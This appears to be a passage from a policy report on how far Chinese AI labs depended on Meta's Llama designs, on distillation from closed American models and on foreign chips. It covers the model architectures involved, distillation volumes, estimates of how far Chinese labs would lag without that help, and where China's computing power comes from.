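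This comparison takes no account of word order, so the model needs a way to represent each token's position. Rotary position embeddings, which researchers at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi Technology published in 2021, treat each query and key as a set of points on a plane and rotate every point by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the token at position m is rotated by mθ and the one at position n by nθ, position affects the comparison only through the difference, (m − n)θ. Tokens at positions 4 and 7 are therefore compared in the same way as tokens at positions 104 and 107. EleutherAI helped popularize the method in the West.

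Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values. A model stores these for all earlier tokens when generating text so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed an extreme version in 2019, in which all heads share a single set, and Google researchers published grouped-query attention in 2023. Meta used it only in the largest Llama 2 model, while 01.AI used it in both of its models.

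SwiGLU, which Shazeer published in 2020, changes the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An ordinary feed-forward network multiplies the token's numbers by two tables of weights. SwiGLU adds a third, which controls how much of each intermediate result gets through. Developers shrink the network's inner width from 4h to (8/3)h, where h is the model's width, so that the total stays at 8h² weights. Yi's report lists this reduction as a change to LLaMA, but Meta had already made it.

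Pre-norm, another component on EleutherAI's list, makes training more stable by rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it. Several groups proposed it, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. Meta invented none of Llama's main components, and two of them came at least partly from Chinese researchers.

EleutherAI's second point was that Meta withheld what made Llama 2 good. Meta disclosed almost nothing in its paper about where the training text came from, and it didn't publish its training code. 01.AI had to build its own data pipeline and training system, as every other developer did. EleutherAI concluded that releasing the Llama 2 weights didn't make it any easier to build a competitor for free.

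That seems too strong. EleutherAI is right about Llama 2, but Meta had been more open about the first LLaMA. The LLaMA paper listed the sources of the model's training text and the share from each, which is how Yang and colleagues at Baichuan knew that Common Crawl made up 67% of that text. The American company Together and its partners used the list in April 2023 to build RedPajama, a free imitation of the dataset. 01.AI compared its own data mix with LLaMA's and its filters with RedPajama's. If the first LLaMA counts as a Western release, this information should count too.

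A list of published components also leaves out the work of choosing among them. By 2023 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, most of which helped little or not at all. Meta picked a handful, trained models of up to 65 billion weights with them and showed that the combination worked. EleutherAI acknowledges that Llama 2 helped to make grouped-query attention standard, and that Llama had become the standard for open-model software, which put developers who used another layout at a disadvantage. But Google had already combined SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and shared keys and values in PaLM, a closed model it described in a 2022 paper, so a careful reader could have arrived at most of Llama's design without Meta. EleutherAI publishes open models itself and has an interest in showing that open releases don't help China, but its facts about the components are easy to check.

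### The slides shown to Li Qiang

Premier Li Qiang heard the strongest official statement of dependence on Llama when he visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on 13 March 2024. State television showed some of the slides from a presentation he saw there. According to the South China Morning Post, the presenters told him that most Chinese language models were built on Llama and that this part of Chinese AI suffered from "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". They also said that training a model with 100 billion weights was "very unstable" because dozens of Chinese-made chips belonged to different families with incompatible software.

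State television didn't name the author. Mendoza (2024), in *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned*, attributes the warning to researchers at BAAI, but his account relies on the South China Morning Post, which noticed Zhipu AI's logo on the slides. Zhipu confirmed it was present during the visit and told the newspaper it had already built a model on the scale of 100 billion weights.

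If Zhipu wrote the slides, it stood to benefit from the claims in them. The company had grown out of the Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B and could present itself as one of the few Chinese developers that didn't depend on Meta. A premier worried about dependence on an American company would be more likely to support Zhipu with money, computing power or government contracts. BAAI had also trained its own models and would have benefited from the same worry. So the slides are weak evidence of how much the strongest labs relied on Llama.

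The slides are better evidence about the industry as a whole. The newspaper counted more than 200 Chinese models at the time, more than 40 of them approved by the government. Most of these could well have used Meta's weights or at least its architecture, since few companies had the chips or engineers to do anything else. But the slides, as the newspaper described them, didn't separate models that used the weights from those that used only the architecture. A company that added Chinese vocabulary to LLaMA would count as "built on Llama", and so would Alibaba, which had trained its models from scratch on three trillion tokens. If Meta had published nothing, only the first company would have had no model.

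### How DeepSeek left Llama's design

DeepSeek's first general language model, released in November 2023, was as close to Llama as Yi was. DeepSeek pretrained it from scratch but used Llama's architecture. The larger version had 67 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens, nearly the same as Llama 2 70B. Within six months, DeepSeek had replaced the two parts of that architecture that cost the most to run.

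DeepSeek first changed the feed-forward network. *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024) presents a mixture-of-experts design, which splits that network into many small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Google had built such models years earlier. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous so that each could specialize more. It also kept some experts active for every token, to hold common knowledge that each specialist would otherwise have to learn. In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 16 billion weights did about as well as Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's own Llama-like 7B model, with about 40% of the computation.

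Mistral had published the weights of Mixtral, also a mixture-of-experts model, only a month before the paper. A month is too short to design, train and test a different version, so DeepSeek can't have learned much from Mixtral. It could have learned nothing about mixture-of-experts design from Llama, because Meta's Llama models were dense until 2025.

If a model sends most tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training goal, but a large penalty makes the model's answers worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another solution. Each expert i gets a score sᵢ for how well it suits the token, and the model picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the program slightly lowers bᵢ for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that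 received too few. This correction affects only which experts are chosen. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes, so the model's output doesn't suffer much. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

The other change was to attention. Suppose a model has 32 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. For every token it reads, it must store 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 numbers in every layer. With grouped-query attention and eight groups, as in the larger Llama models, it stores 2,048. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the token's key and value information for all heads into one short list, say 512 numbers, and stores only that. The model rebuilds keys and values when needed by multiplying the list by a table of learned weights.

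Rotary embeddings complicate this because the rotation depends on the token's position, and the model would have to apply it after rebuilding the key. DeepSeek solved this by giving each token a small extra key that carries only the position. With 64 numbers for that key, the model stores 576 numbers per token and layer, about 7% of the original 8,192. This is consistent with a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's attention uses 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. Using less memory lets a chip serve more users at once or handle longer texts.

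DeepSeek combined both changes in V2, released in May 2024, and kept them in V3. According to 36Kr, V2 cost one yuan per million tokens to run, about a seventh as much as Llama 3 70B and a seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Other Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks.

V3 was still a Transformer with rotary embeddings. One of its additions, training the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, builds on a paper that Meta researchers published in the spring of 2024. DeepSeek also published V3's weights on Hugging Face, where developers had built much of the software around Llama. So the company still used Western work, but by then very little of it came from the Llama models themselves, and the design behind V3's low training cost was mostly DeepSeek's own.

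### What Liang Wenfeng said about following

Liang explained the decision to change the design in his July 2024 interview with 36Kr, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full. The interviewer said that most Chinese companies simply copied the current Llama. Liang thought this suited only companies in a hurry to launch an app. He also estimated that Llama's structure was about two generations behind the world's best in training efficiency and running cost. DeepSeek had limited resources and wanted to build artificial general intelligence, so it needed a better structure.

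If Liang was right, a lab with few chips that copied Llama's design at full size would use more compute than necessary on every training run and every customer. He was promoting a rival design and didn't explain how he counted generations, but the low price of V2 and the results of V3 suggest that he wasn't exaggerating much.

He was harder on the Chinese industry than many of its American critics. He said people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". In his view, Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from them, and unless that changed, China would always be a follower. He thought they had enough money but lacked the confidence and organization to try something new.

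The interview also gives some idea of how much work it took to stop following existing designs. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team needed months to make it work. One AI researcher told 36Kr that most companies would have rejected the idea at the planning stage, because hardly anyone had successfully changed attention at scale. Liang said more generally, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." This applies to Llama too. Its components were all public, but testing them still took chips and weeks. A lab that copied Meta's design in 2023 could put off that testing until its engineers had the experience to improve on the design.

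DeepSeek may have benefited in this way. It had never published a language model, and in 2023 it could use a layout it knew would work while it learned to clean data and run large training jobs. It also had a model to measure its new designs against. Nobody outside the company knows how much time this saved. A team that invented latent attention within months could surely have assembled SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and pre-norm from papers, so a saving of a few weeks to a few months is more plausible than a year.

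### Followers and leaders

Documented borrowing varied widely between groups of Chinese developers. The largest group continued training Meta's weights or adapted models that others had derived from them. It included university teams, companies building chatbots for one industry, and probably the teams behind many of the 200 models that existed in March 2024. Many of these developers could not have produced a comparable model in 2023 without LLaMA. Cui's team, which had 48 chips, is typical in this respect, though few others documented their work so well.

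Baichuan and 01.AI belong to a smaller group of labs that pretrained their own models using a design close to Llama's. They had about a thousand chips or more, good engineers and their own data pipelines. Llama gave them a design they didn't have to test, an example of how to spend a training budget, and compatibility with existing software from the start. For companies that had to impress investors within months, these advantages mattered more than the compute they saved. 01.AI reached a billion-dollar valuation within eight months of its founding, and it would have struggled to do so if it had first spent half a year comparing designs.

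Llama's design gave Baichuan and 01.AI a quick start, but neither company stayed near the front. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 ranking of the 25 best open-weight models, based on votes by users who compared the models' answers. All but two of the models are Chinese, and they come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the delivery company Meituan. Liang had predicted in 2024 that only two or three of the other six large Chinese model start-ups would survive. Rankings of this kind can be gamed, and Baichuan and 01.AI may have lost ground for commercial reasons.

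The leading Chinese labs developed their models in different ways. Z.ai had its own line of models before LLaMA was released. Alibaba had trained large models since 2021 but still chose Llama's architecture for Qwen. DeepSeek started with Llama's architecture and then abandoned it. None of them is known to have built a flagship model from Meta's weights, although DeepSeek did fine-tune small Llama models on R1's answers as a side product. All three paid for their own pretraining every time and kept the engineers who knew how to do it.

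The slides' claim is therefore compatible with a fairly small effect on the leading labs. Most Chinese models could have been built on Llama in 2024 even if the few that determined how close China was to the frontier took only a layout, some training choices and a software standard from it. These probably saved Alibaba and DeepSeek months at most, mainly in 2023. That estimate would be too low if the leading labs also hired many engineers who had learned their trade by adapting Meta's weights. The labs' technical reports would not show such hiring.

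## Whether papers and closed American models could have replaced the releases

A Chinese lab without access to LLaMA could still have read Google's and OpenAI's papers and trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers. Losing a release would have hurt such a lab only to the extent that these routes were slower.

Commey's formula for how long a group waits for an equivalent model also works for a group with several routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab needs an average of 12 months to reach a certain level by working from papers, 12 months by learning from a closed model, and 6 months by building on a released one. The routes' monthly chances of success add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the expected wait is one divided by that sum, or 3 months. Without the release, the sum is 1/6 and the wait is 6 months, so the release saves 3 months.

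If learning from the closed model took 3 months instead of 12, the expected wait would be about 1.7 months with the release and 2.4 months without it. Removing the release would then delay the lab by only about 0.7 months, even though the release is as good as before. In general, if the release succeeds at rate r and the other routes together succeed at rate R, removing the release delays the lab by 1/R − 1/(R + r). So two people who agree about everything Llama offered can still differ by a factor of four in their estimates of how much time it saved, if they disagree about how fast the other routes were.

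Commey assumes that the routes are independent, so nothing can speed up or slow down several of them at once. That assumption is doubtful for Chinese labs, because a chip shortage slows every route that ends in a long training run but hardly slows a download. If a shortage doubled the wait on the two 12-month routes in the first example and left the release at 6 months, removing the release would add 8 months to the wait instead of 3. In the autumn of 2026, American companies made distillation harder just as Washington tightened the rules on renting chips, as Tom's Hardware reported, so two routes slowed down together.

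The routes can also depend on each other. A lab that wants to train on a closed model's answers needs a model to train, and in 2023 that was often LLaMA. If removing the release pushed the closed-model route in the second example back from 3 months to 12, the delay would be 4.3 months instead of 0.7. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese labs had good models of their own when they began to learn from closed ones.

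### Rebuilding a model from public information

In late 2020, DeepMind won the protein-prediction contest CASP14 with AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Other researchers knew roughly how the system was organized, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. On 15 July 2021, the day DeepMind published its paper, a small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute.

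A good team that knew a result was possible, and roughly how to achieve it, got most of the way there in about seven months without a release. But RoseTTAFold took only about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a two-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. The case is evidence that ideas spread quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly a lab with few chips could rebuild a large language model.

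Reasoning models are a closer comparison. OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It didn't publish the weights or the details of the method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, according to dates Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, gave Congress.

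No Western developer had published the weights of a comparable reasoning model, so DeepSeek had none to copy. It built R1 from its own V3 model using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method it had published earlier in 2024. Epoch estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and V3's at 3.4 × 10²⁴, so the reasoning stage apparently added less than a fifth to V3's compute. R1 is probably the best evidence that, by late 2024, a leading Chinese lab could follow a closed American model without help from an open one.

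Three points complicate this case. OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than four months. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. If that is true, R1 relied on distillation as well as on public information. Adding reasoning to a strong pretrained model also took unusually few resources. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within two weeks of the announcement.

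Chinese labs seem to have become much faster at catching up with American models. A Chinese model matched GPT-3 after 27 months, passed GPT-4 after 14 and matched o1 after about four. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper but said almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 or o1, so better disclosure can't explain the trend. Over that period the labs gained more money, more experienced engineers and better models to start from. Some of those engineers had learned by studying Llama in detail, however, so Western weights may partly explain how quickly the labs later caught up without using them. The three intervals are also hard to compare, because they come from different tests and o1 was a smaller step to copy than GPT-4.

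Epoch is sceptical that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new technique on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would move on in that time. Epoch also cites an economics paper on ordinary companies, which found that when rivals with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%, a real but small benefit.

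This doubt is about whether public information could bring a lab level with the leader. To replace Llama, public information only had to bring a lab to Llama's level, which was behind the frontier. The strongest labs could get there from papers sooner than they could match the leader. But they would still need Epoch's three months of training, which a lab that downloads weights skips.

### What distillation can transfer

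In its strict sense, distillation uses more than a model's answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 96% and "Sydney" 3%, and strict distillation trains the student model to reproduce those percentages. A closed service doesn't give its customers the full set of percentages, which only someone with the weights can compute. Labs that learn from closed models mostly train on the finished text instead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, would rather call this synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

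In the best-documented experiment, DeepSeek had its R1 model write 800,000 worked examples and trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI collected the results on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science).

| Model | Active weights (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
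| Qwen-32B trained on R1 | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B trained on R1 | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B trained on R1 | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B trained on R1 | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model lost only 4.5 points on MATH but 22 on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch finds this difference suspicious and doesn't trust either figure as a measure of general ability. It also cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which are much smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

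The Qwen experiment doesn't measure what Chinese labs gained from American models, because both the teacher, R1, and the students were Chinese. R1 also showed its full reasoning, which American companies mostly hide, so a lab that learned from a closed American model would probably have gained less from each example than these students did.

The growing importance of reinforcement learning has also changed the role of distillation. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It argues that Chinese labs can pick up the resulting skills cheaply by imitation, citing a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on R1's examples. Lambert thinks the shift has made imitation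 less useful, because reinforcement learning works on a model's own attempts and another model's attempts can't replace them.

They are probably describing different stages of the same process. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has very few successes to learn from. If worked examples from a stronger model raise the rate to one in ten, the same compute produces 100 times as many successes. This is roughly what Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls help with the "cold-start" of reasoning. The lab still has to run the rest of the training itself, and according to Lambert, Chinese labs' published research shows that they are very good at it.

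Access to a closed model doesn't give a lab pretrained weights to build on, however. When Cui's team adapted LLaMA to Chinese in 2023, some of its training examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the model it trained on them was Meta's. Without LLaMA, the team could still have used those examples, but it would have had to train a worse model on them. Similarly, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, could buy access to the best American models in 2026, yet it built its Composer 2 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute.

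### How much Chinese labs took from closed models

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which published them at different times and for different companies.

| Published | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
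| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | three months |
| September 2026 | Five companies together | over 180 million | five months |

The February figures come from Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Interconnects. The Alibaba figure comes from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, and the five-company total from the Hindustan Times. Alibaba probably accounts for about five-sixths of the September total, which leaves roughly 30 million for the other four companies, so adding the two September rows would count Alibaba twice. The September total is about 11 times the February one, but some of the increase may reflect better detection.

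All of these claims come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in restrictions on these competitors, although OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The counts also can't show what the companies did with the answers.

Lambert thought the February numbers were less alarming than the announcement suggested. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, perhaps the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is about 40 to 100 times as much as DeepSeek used to distill R1, and Lambert agreed that so much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities,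 and he warned that some student models get worse when trained on a particular teacher model's outputs.

His estimate predates the September disclosure. At the same number of tokens per exchange, 180 million exchanges would total 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, or 12% to 30% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That certainly overstates the amount of useful data, because coding tools resend much of the earlier conversation with every request. Still, even if distillation was too small to matter in February, it may have mattered by September.

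Other sceptics also had not seen the larger numbers, though their reasoning may well be right. Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April that distillation does "not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to genuine innovations in Chinese papers and the large number of Chinese researchers at top conferences, and thought distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent. Beren wrote in June that distillation was helpful but "far from being the primary driver".

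The September figures also complicate one explanation of who distills. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the companies named in February were independent labs short of good training data, which large technology groups can get more easily. That fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Alibaba, one of the largest technology groups in China. A simpler explanation is that a strong model's answers are useful to anyone short of chips, because the American company's chips generate them. Lambert makes a similar point when he calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

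The accounts agree most on what the labs wanted to learn. Anthropic reported that MiniMax concentrated on coding agents, models that write and run programs over many steps, and that Alibaba targeted software engineering and long tasks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask a model. So distillation may have helped a great deal with coding and much less with, say, factual knowledge.

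### Is distillation the main reason China kept up?

The broadest look at how Chinese developers use American models to train their own is a Reuters review from November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working together on a programming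 problem.

The review shows that distillation spread from universities into industry and that the government encouraged the general technique. It can't show how much better the resulting models were, and most of its examples concern particular skills or smaller models. In 2023 Cui's team had to use Meta's weights, but by late 2024 a Chinese team could train a Chinese model on answers from American ones. From then on, these teams could use closed American models without needing open ones.

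Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation had narrowed the gap. A US official familiar with talks between the two governments said Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have reasons to take these positions, and the article gives no estimate that would settle the disagreement.

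*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is a more detailed Chinese reply. It argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but can't pass on the architecture or make the model cheap to run. DeepSeek is best known for its low running costs and for architectural work such as latent attention. The paper also accuses Americans of a double standard, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on text from OpenAI's models, and because Cursor built on Moonshot's models.

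The point about architecture is correct, and it is a good answer to the claim that Chinese models are simply copies. But the essay also describes Chinese models as level with the best from Silicon Valley on several kinds of task, which is hard to accept in general given the measured lags. It also concedes that American restrictions could, in the short term, make the late stages of training more expensive and leave a gap in the supply of good synthetic data, which suggests that American models contributed more than a little.

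According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. The official published no evidence. The reply is convincing for pretraining, which takes months, but less so for post-training, where a few weeks might be enough to add new examples. It also doesn't rule out that Moonshot used earlier Claude models.

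ByteDance comes closest to a test of this. Zhang Yiming's ban of July 2026 covered every model made outside ByteDance, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The newsletter also mentions a report by The Information, an American outlet, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, which differs from the motive Zhang gave his staff.

ByteDance lost ground after its 2026 ban on distillation, which suggests that distillation had helped it a lot, but it isn't clear which models it had been distilling. It had already banned distillation from closed models in 2023, after distilling from OpenAI's products. If staff obeyed that rule, the 2026 ban can only have added open models, and most of the best of those were Chinese, so ByteDance would have fallen behind because it stopped learning from other Chinese labs. If they didn't, the lost ground is evidence that closed American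 models had helped. Nobody outside the company knows which is true, and ByteDance isn't typical in any case, because it has other revenue to support it while its models are second-rate.

### Estimates of the lag without American help

Some analysts think that Chinese labs couldn't have kept up without American ones, but that they depend mainly on closed models and would have lost little if Meta had published nothing. Two explanations of China's progress leave out Llama. 80,000 Hours argues that China is keeping up but couldn't do so without American help, mainly rented and smuggled chips and distillation. In an essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation.

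The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk's description of the method, IFP starts from the top American labs' compute advantage, which is about 16 times what the Chinese labs have, even counting what they rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this gap should put China about 13 months behind. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers half of that lag, or 6.5 months.

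80,000 Hours compares the same effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures fit a rule in which each doubling of compute equals a fixed number of months. A sixteenfold compute gap is four doublings, so 13 months works out to 3.25 months per doubling. Quadrupling Chinese compute leaves a fourfold gap, or two doublings, which equals 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed compute gap. With a tenfold gap, the figure Epoch uses for labs short of compute, the rule predicts a lag of about 10.8 months. If Chinese labs are 6.5 months behind, distillation and everything else have to account for only 4.3 months, instead of the 6.5 months left by a 16-fold gap. It also isn't clear what the 16-fold figure refers to, since ChinaTalk compares the top labs of each country, while 80,000 Hours compares the two countries' total AI computing power.

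The estimate also attributes all of China's net catching up to distillation, which cuts the lag from 13 months to 6.5, the figure 80,000 Hours gives for China's actual position. This implies that Chinese efficiency, published papers and Western open releases added nothing, or only offset disadvantages that the calculation ignores. At least one such disadvantage was large in 2024, when Liang Wenfeng thought Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. If that still held, the rule would put Chinese labs 19.5 months behind before any help, and their actual lag of 6.5 months would leave 13 months of recovery to explain.

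The evidence from R1 is also weak. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models and could see all of its reasoning. A lab trying to keep pace with Claude can't see all of Claude's reasoning and needs a model about as capable as Claude. But Chinese labs collected far more text from Claude than DeepSeek used in that experiment, so it is hard to say whether the R1 results overstate or understate what distilling Claude could achieve.

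ChinaTalk builds on IFP's figure to answer the broader question of how far behind Chinese labs would be if they couldn't follow American ones at all. It calls everything they gain by following "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. This includes distillation, but also techniques that American labs have already shown to work, training tasks and datasets that get much cheaper after a few months, published research, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

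ChinaTalk gets most of the second number by adding about 6.5 months from IFP to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found from 2023 to 2025, so the number can't independently confirm IFP's result. ChinaTalk also believes that the true lag is two months longer, because American companies keep finished models to themselves, and that drafting is worth somewhat more than distillation alone. Those adjustments would bring the total to more than 15 months. Saif Khan similarly estimates that the gap would almost double without distillation, but from a starting gap of three to six months, that gives at most about a year.

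Despite these problems, the basic claim seems plausible. Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones but are only months behind, and they have collected a great deal of text from American models. A reasonable guess is that help from closed models put them about half a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been in 2026, though two months or ten would be hard to rule out.

We can't infer from that half year how much open releases contributed, or that they contributed nothing. Drafting includes papers, gossip and closed models, all of which Chinese labs would still have had if Western developers had published no weights. The observed seven months that ChinaTalk starts from already reflect whatever the releases contributed. IFP arrives at 13 months by assuming that Chinese labs get about as much out of each unit of compute as American labs do. If their engineers became that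 efficient partly by studying Llama, the assumption already includes Llama's contribution.

Both estimates are also for 2026, when Chinese labs had strong models of their own and were sending Claude tens of millions of requests a month. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 and Claude had just come out. A new Chinese lab could have started collecting answers from closed models fairly soon, but unless it used somebody else's weights, it would have had to pretrain its own model before it could train on those answers.

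## Whether Chinese labs had enough computing power of their own

The argument that Western open releases made little difference depends on Chinese labs having had enough chips, and the opposing argument depends on them having been short of chips. People often confuse whether the labs had enough computing power with whether China supplied it. A lab in Hangzhou may have enough computing power that China didn't supply, because it owns thousands of chips designed in California and rents thousands more in Malaysia.

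### Where the chips came from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up Chinese compute by source through roughly the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100.

| Source | Mostly acquired | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and an AMD counterpart, bought before the first controls | 2020–2022 | 63,000 | – |
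| A800 and H800 | 2022–2023 | 155,000 | – |
| H20 and an AMD counterpart | 2024–2025 | 245,000 | – |
| Smuggled chips | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | since 2024 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | not dated | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, though ChinaTalk still warns against expecting much precision. The legal purchases, in the first three rows, are the best documented and add up to the equivalent of 395,000 to 570,000 H100s. Nearly 1.5 million H20s make up about half of that. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 here because it is slow at arithmetic, but it reads its memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better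 than an H100 for running models.

Nvidia's H200 has so far added almost nothing to Chinese labs' computing power. The US licensed sales early in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that spring that Nvidia hadn't shipped any of the chips. The US required buyers to use them inside China, but the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. In August TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, still considered deliveries highly uncertain.

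Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, and much of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that more of the chips were of Nvidia's newest generation. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, or roughly a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year (anywhere from 1% to 40%). The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model. All three also rely on guesses about how much smuggling went unnoticed. They agree that few Chinese companies had reason to smuggle until late 2023, because they could legally buy chips almost as good as the forbidden ones.

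Rented capacity is the largest source of computing power and the least certain. ChinaTalk adds up known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Chinese labs can probably use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. In training, the constant traffic is between chips in the same building, and the data has to be sent there only once. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives of training data in their suitcases, to use about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.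 Anthropic wants this route closed, but the claim comes from the newspaper's reporting.

The table also leaves out gaming cards, which Epoch AI excludes from its counts of Nvidia's sales. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI work in 2026.

If the rented chips are American as well, American designs supply about 1.9 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds. 80,000 Hours expects the same share at the end of 2027. Chinese makers' share of a single year's sales inside China is higher than the remaining third, but those sales leave out rented chips and most of what companies had bought earlier. Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* (2026) reports that Chinese makers took nearly 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, and TrendForce expects them to take almost 90% of the high-end chip market in 2026.

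### How large the American lead is

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute run from about 7 to about 50, because they compare different things:

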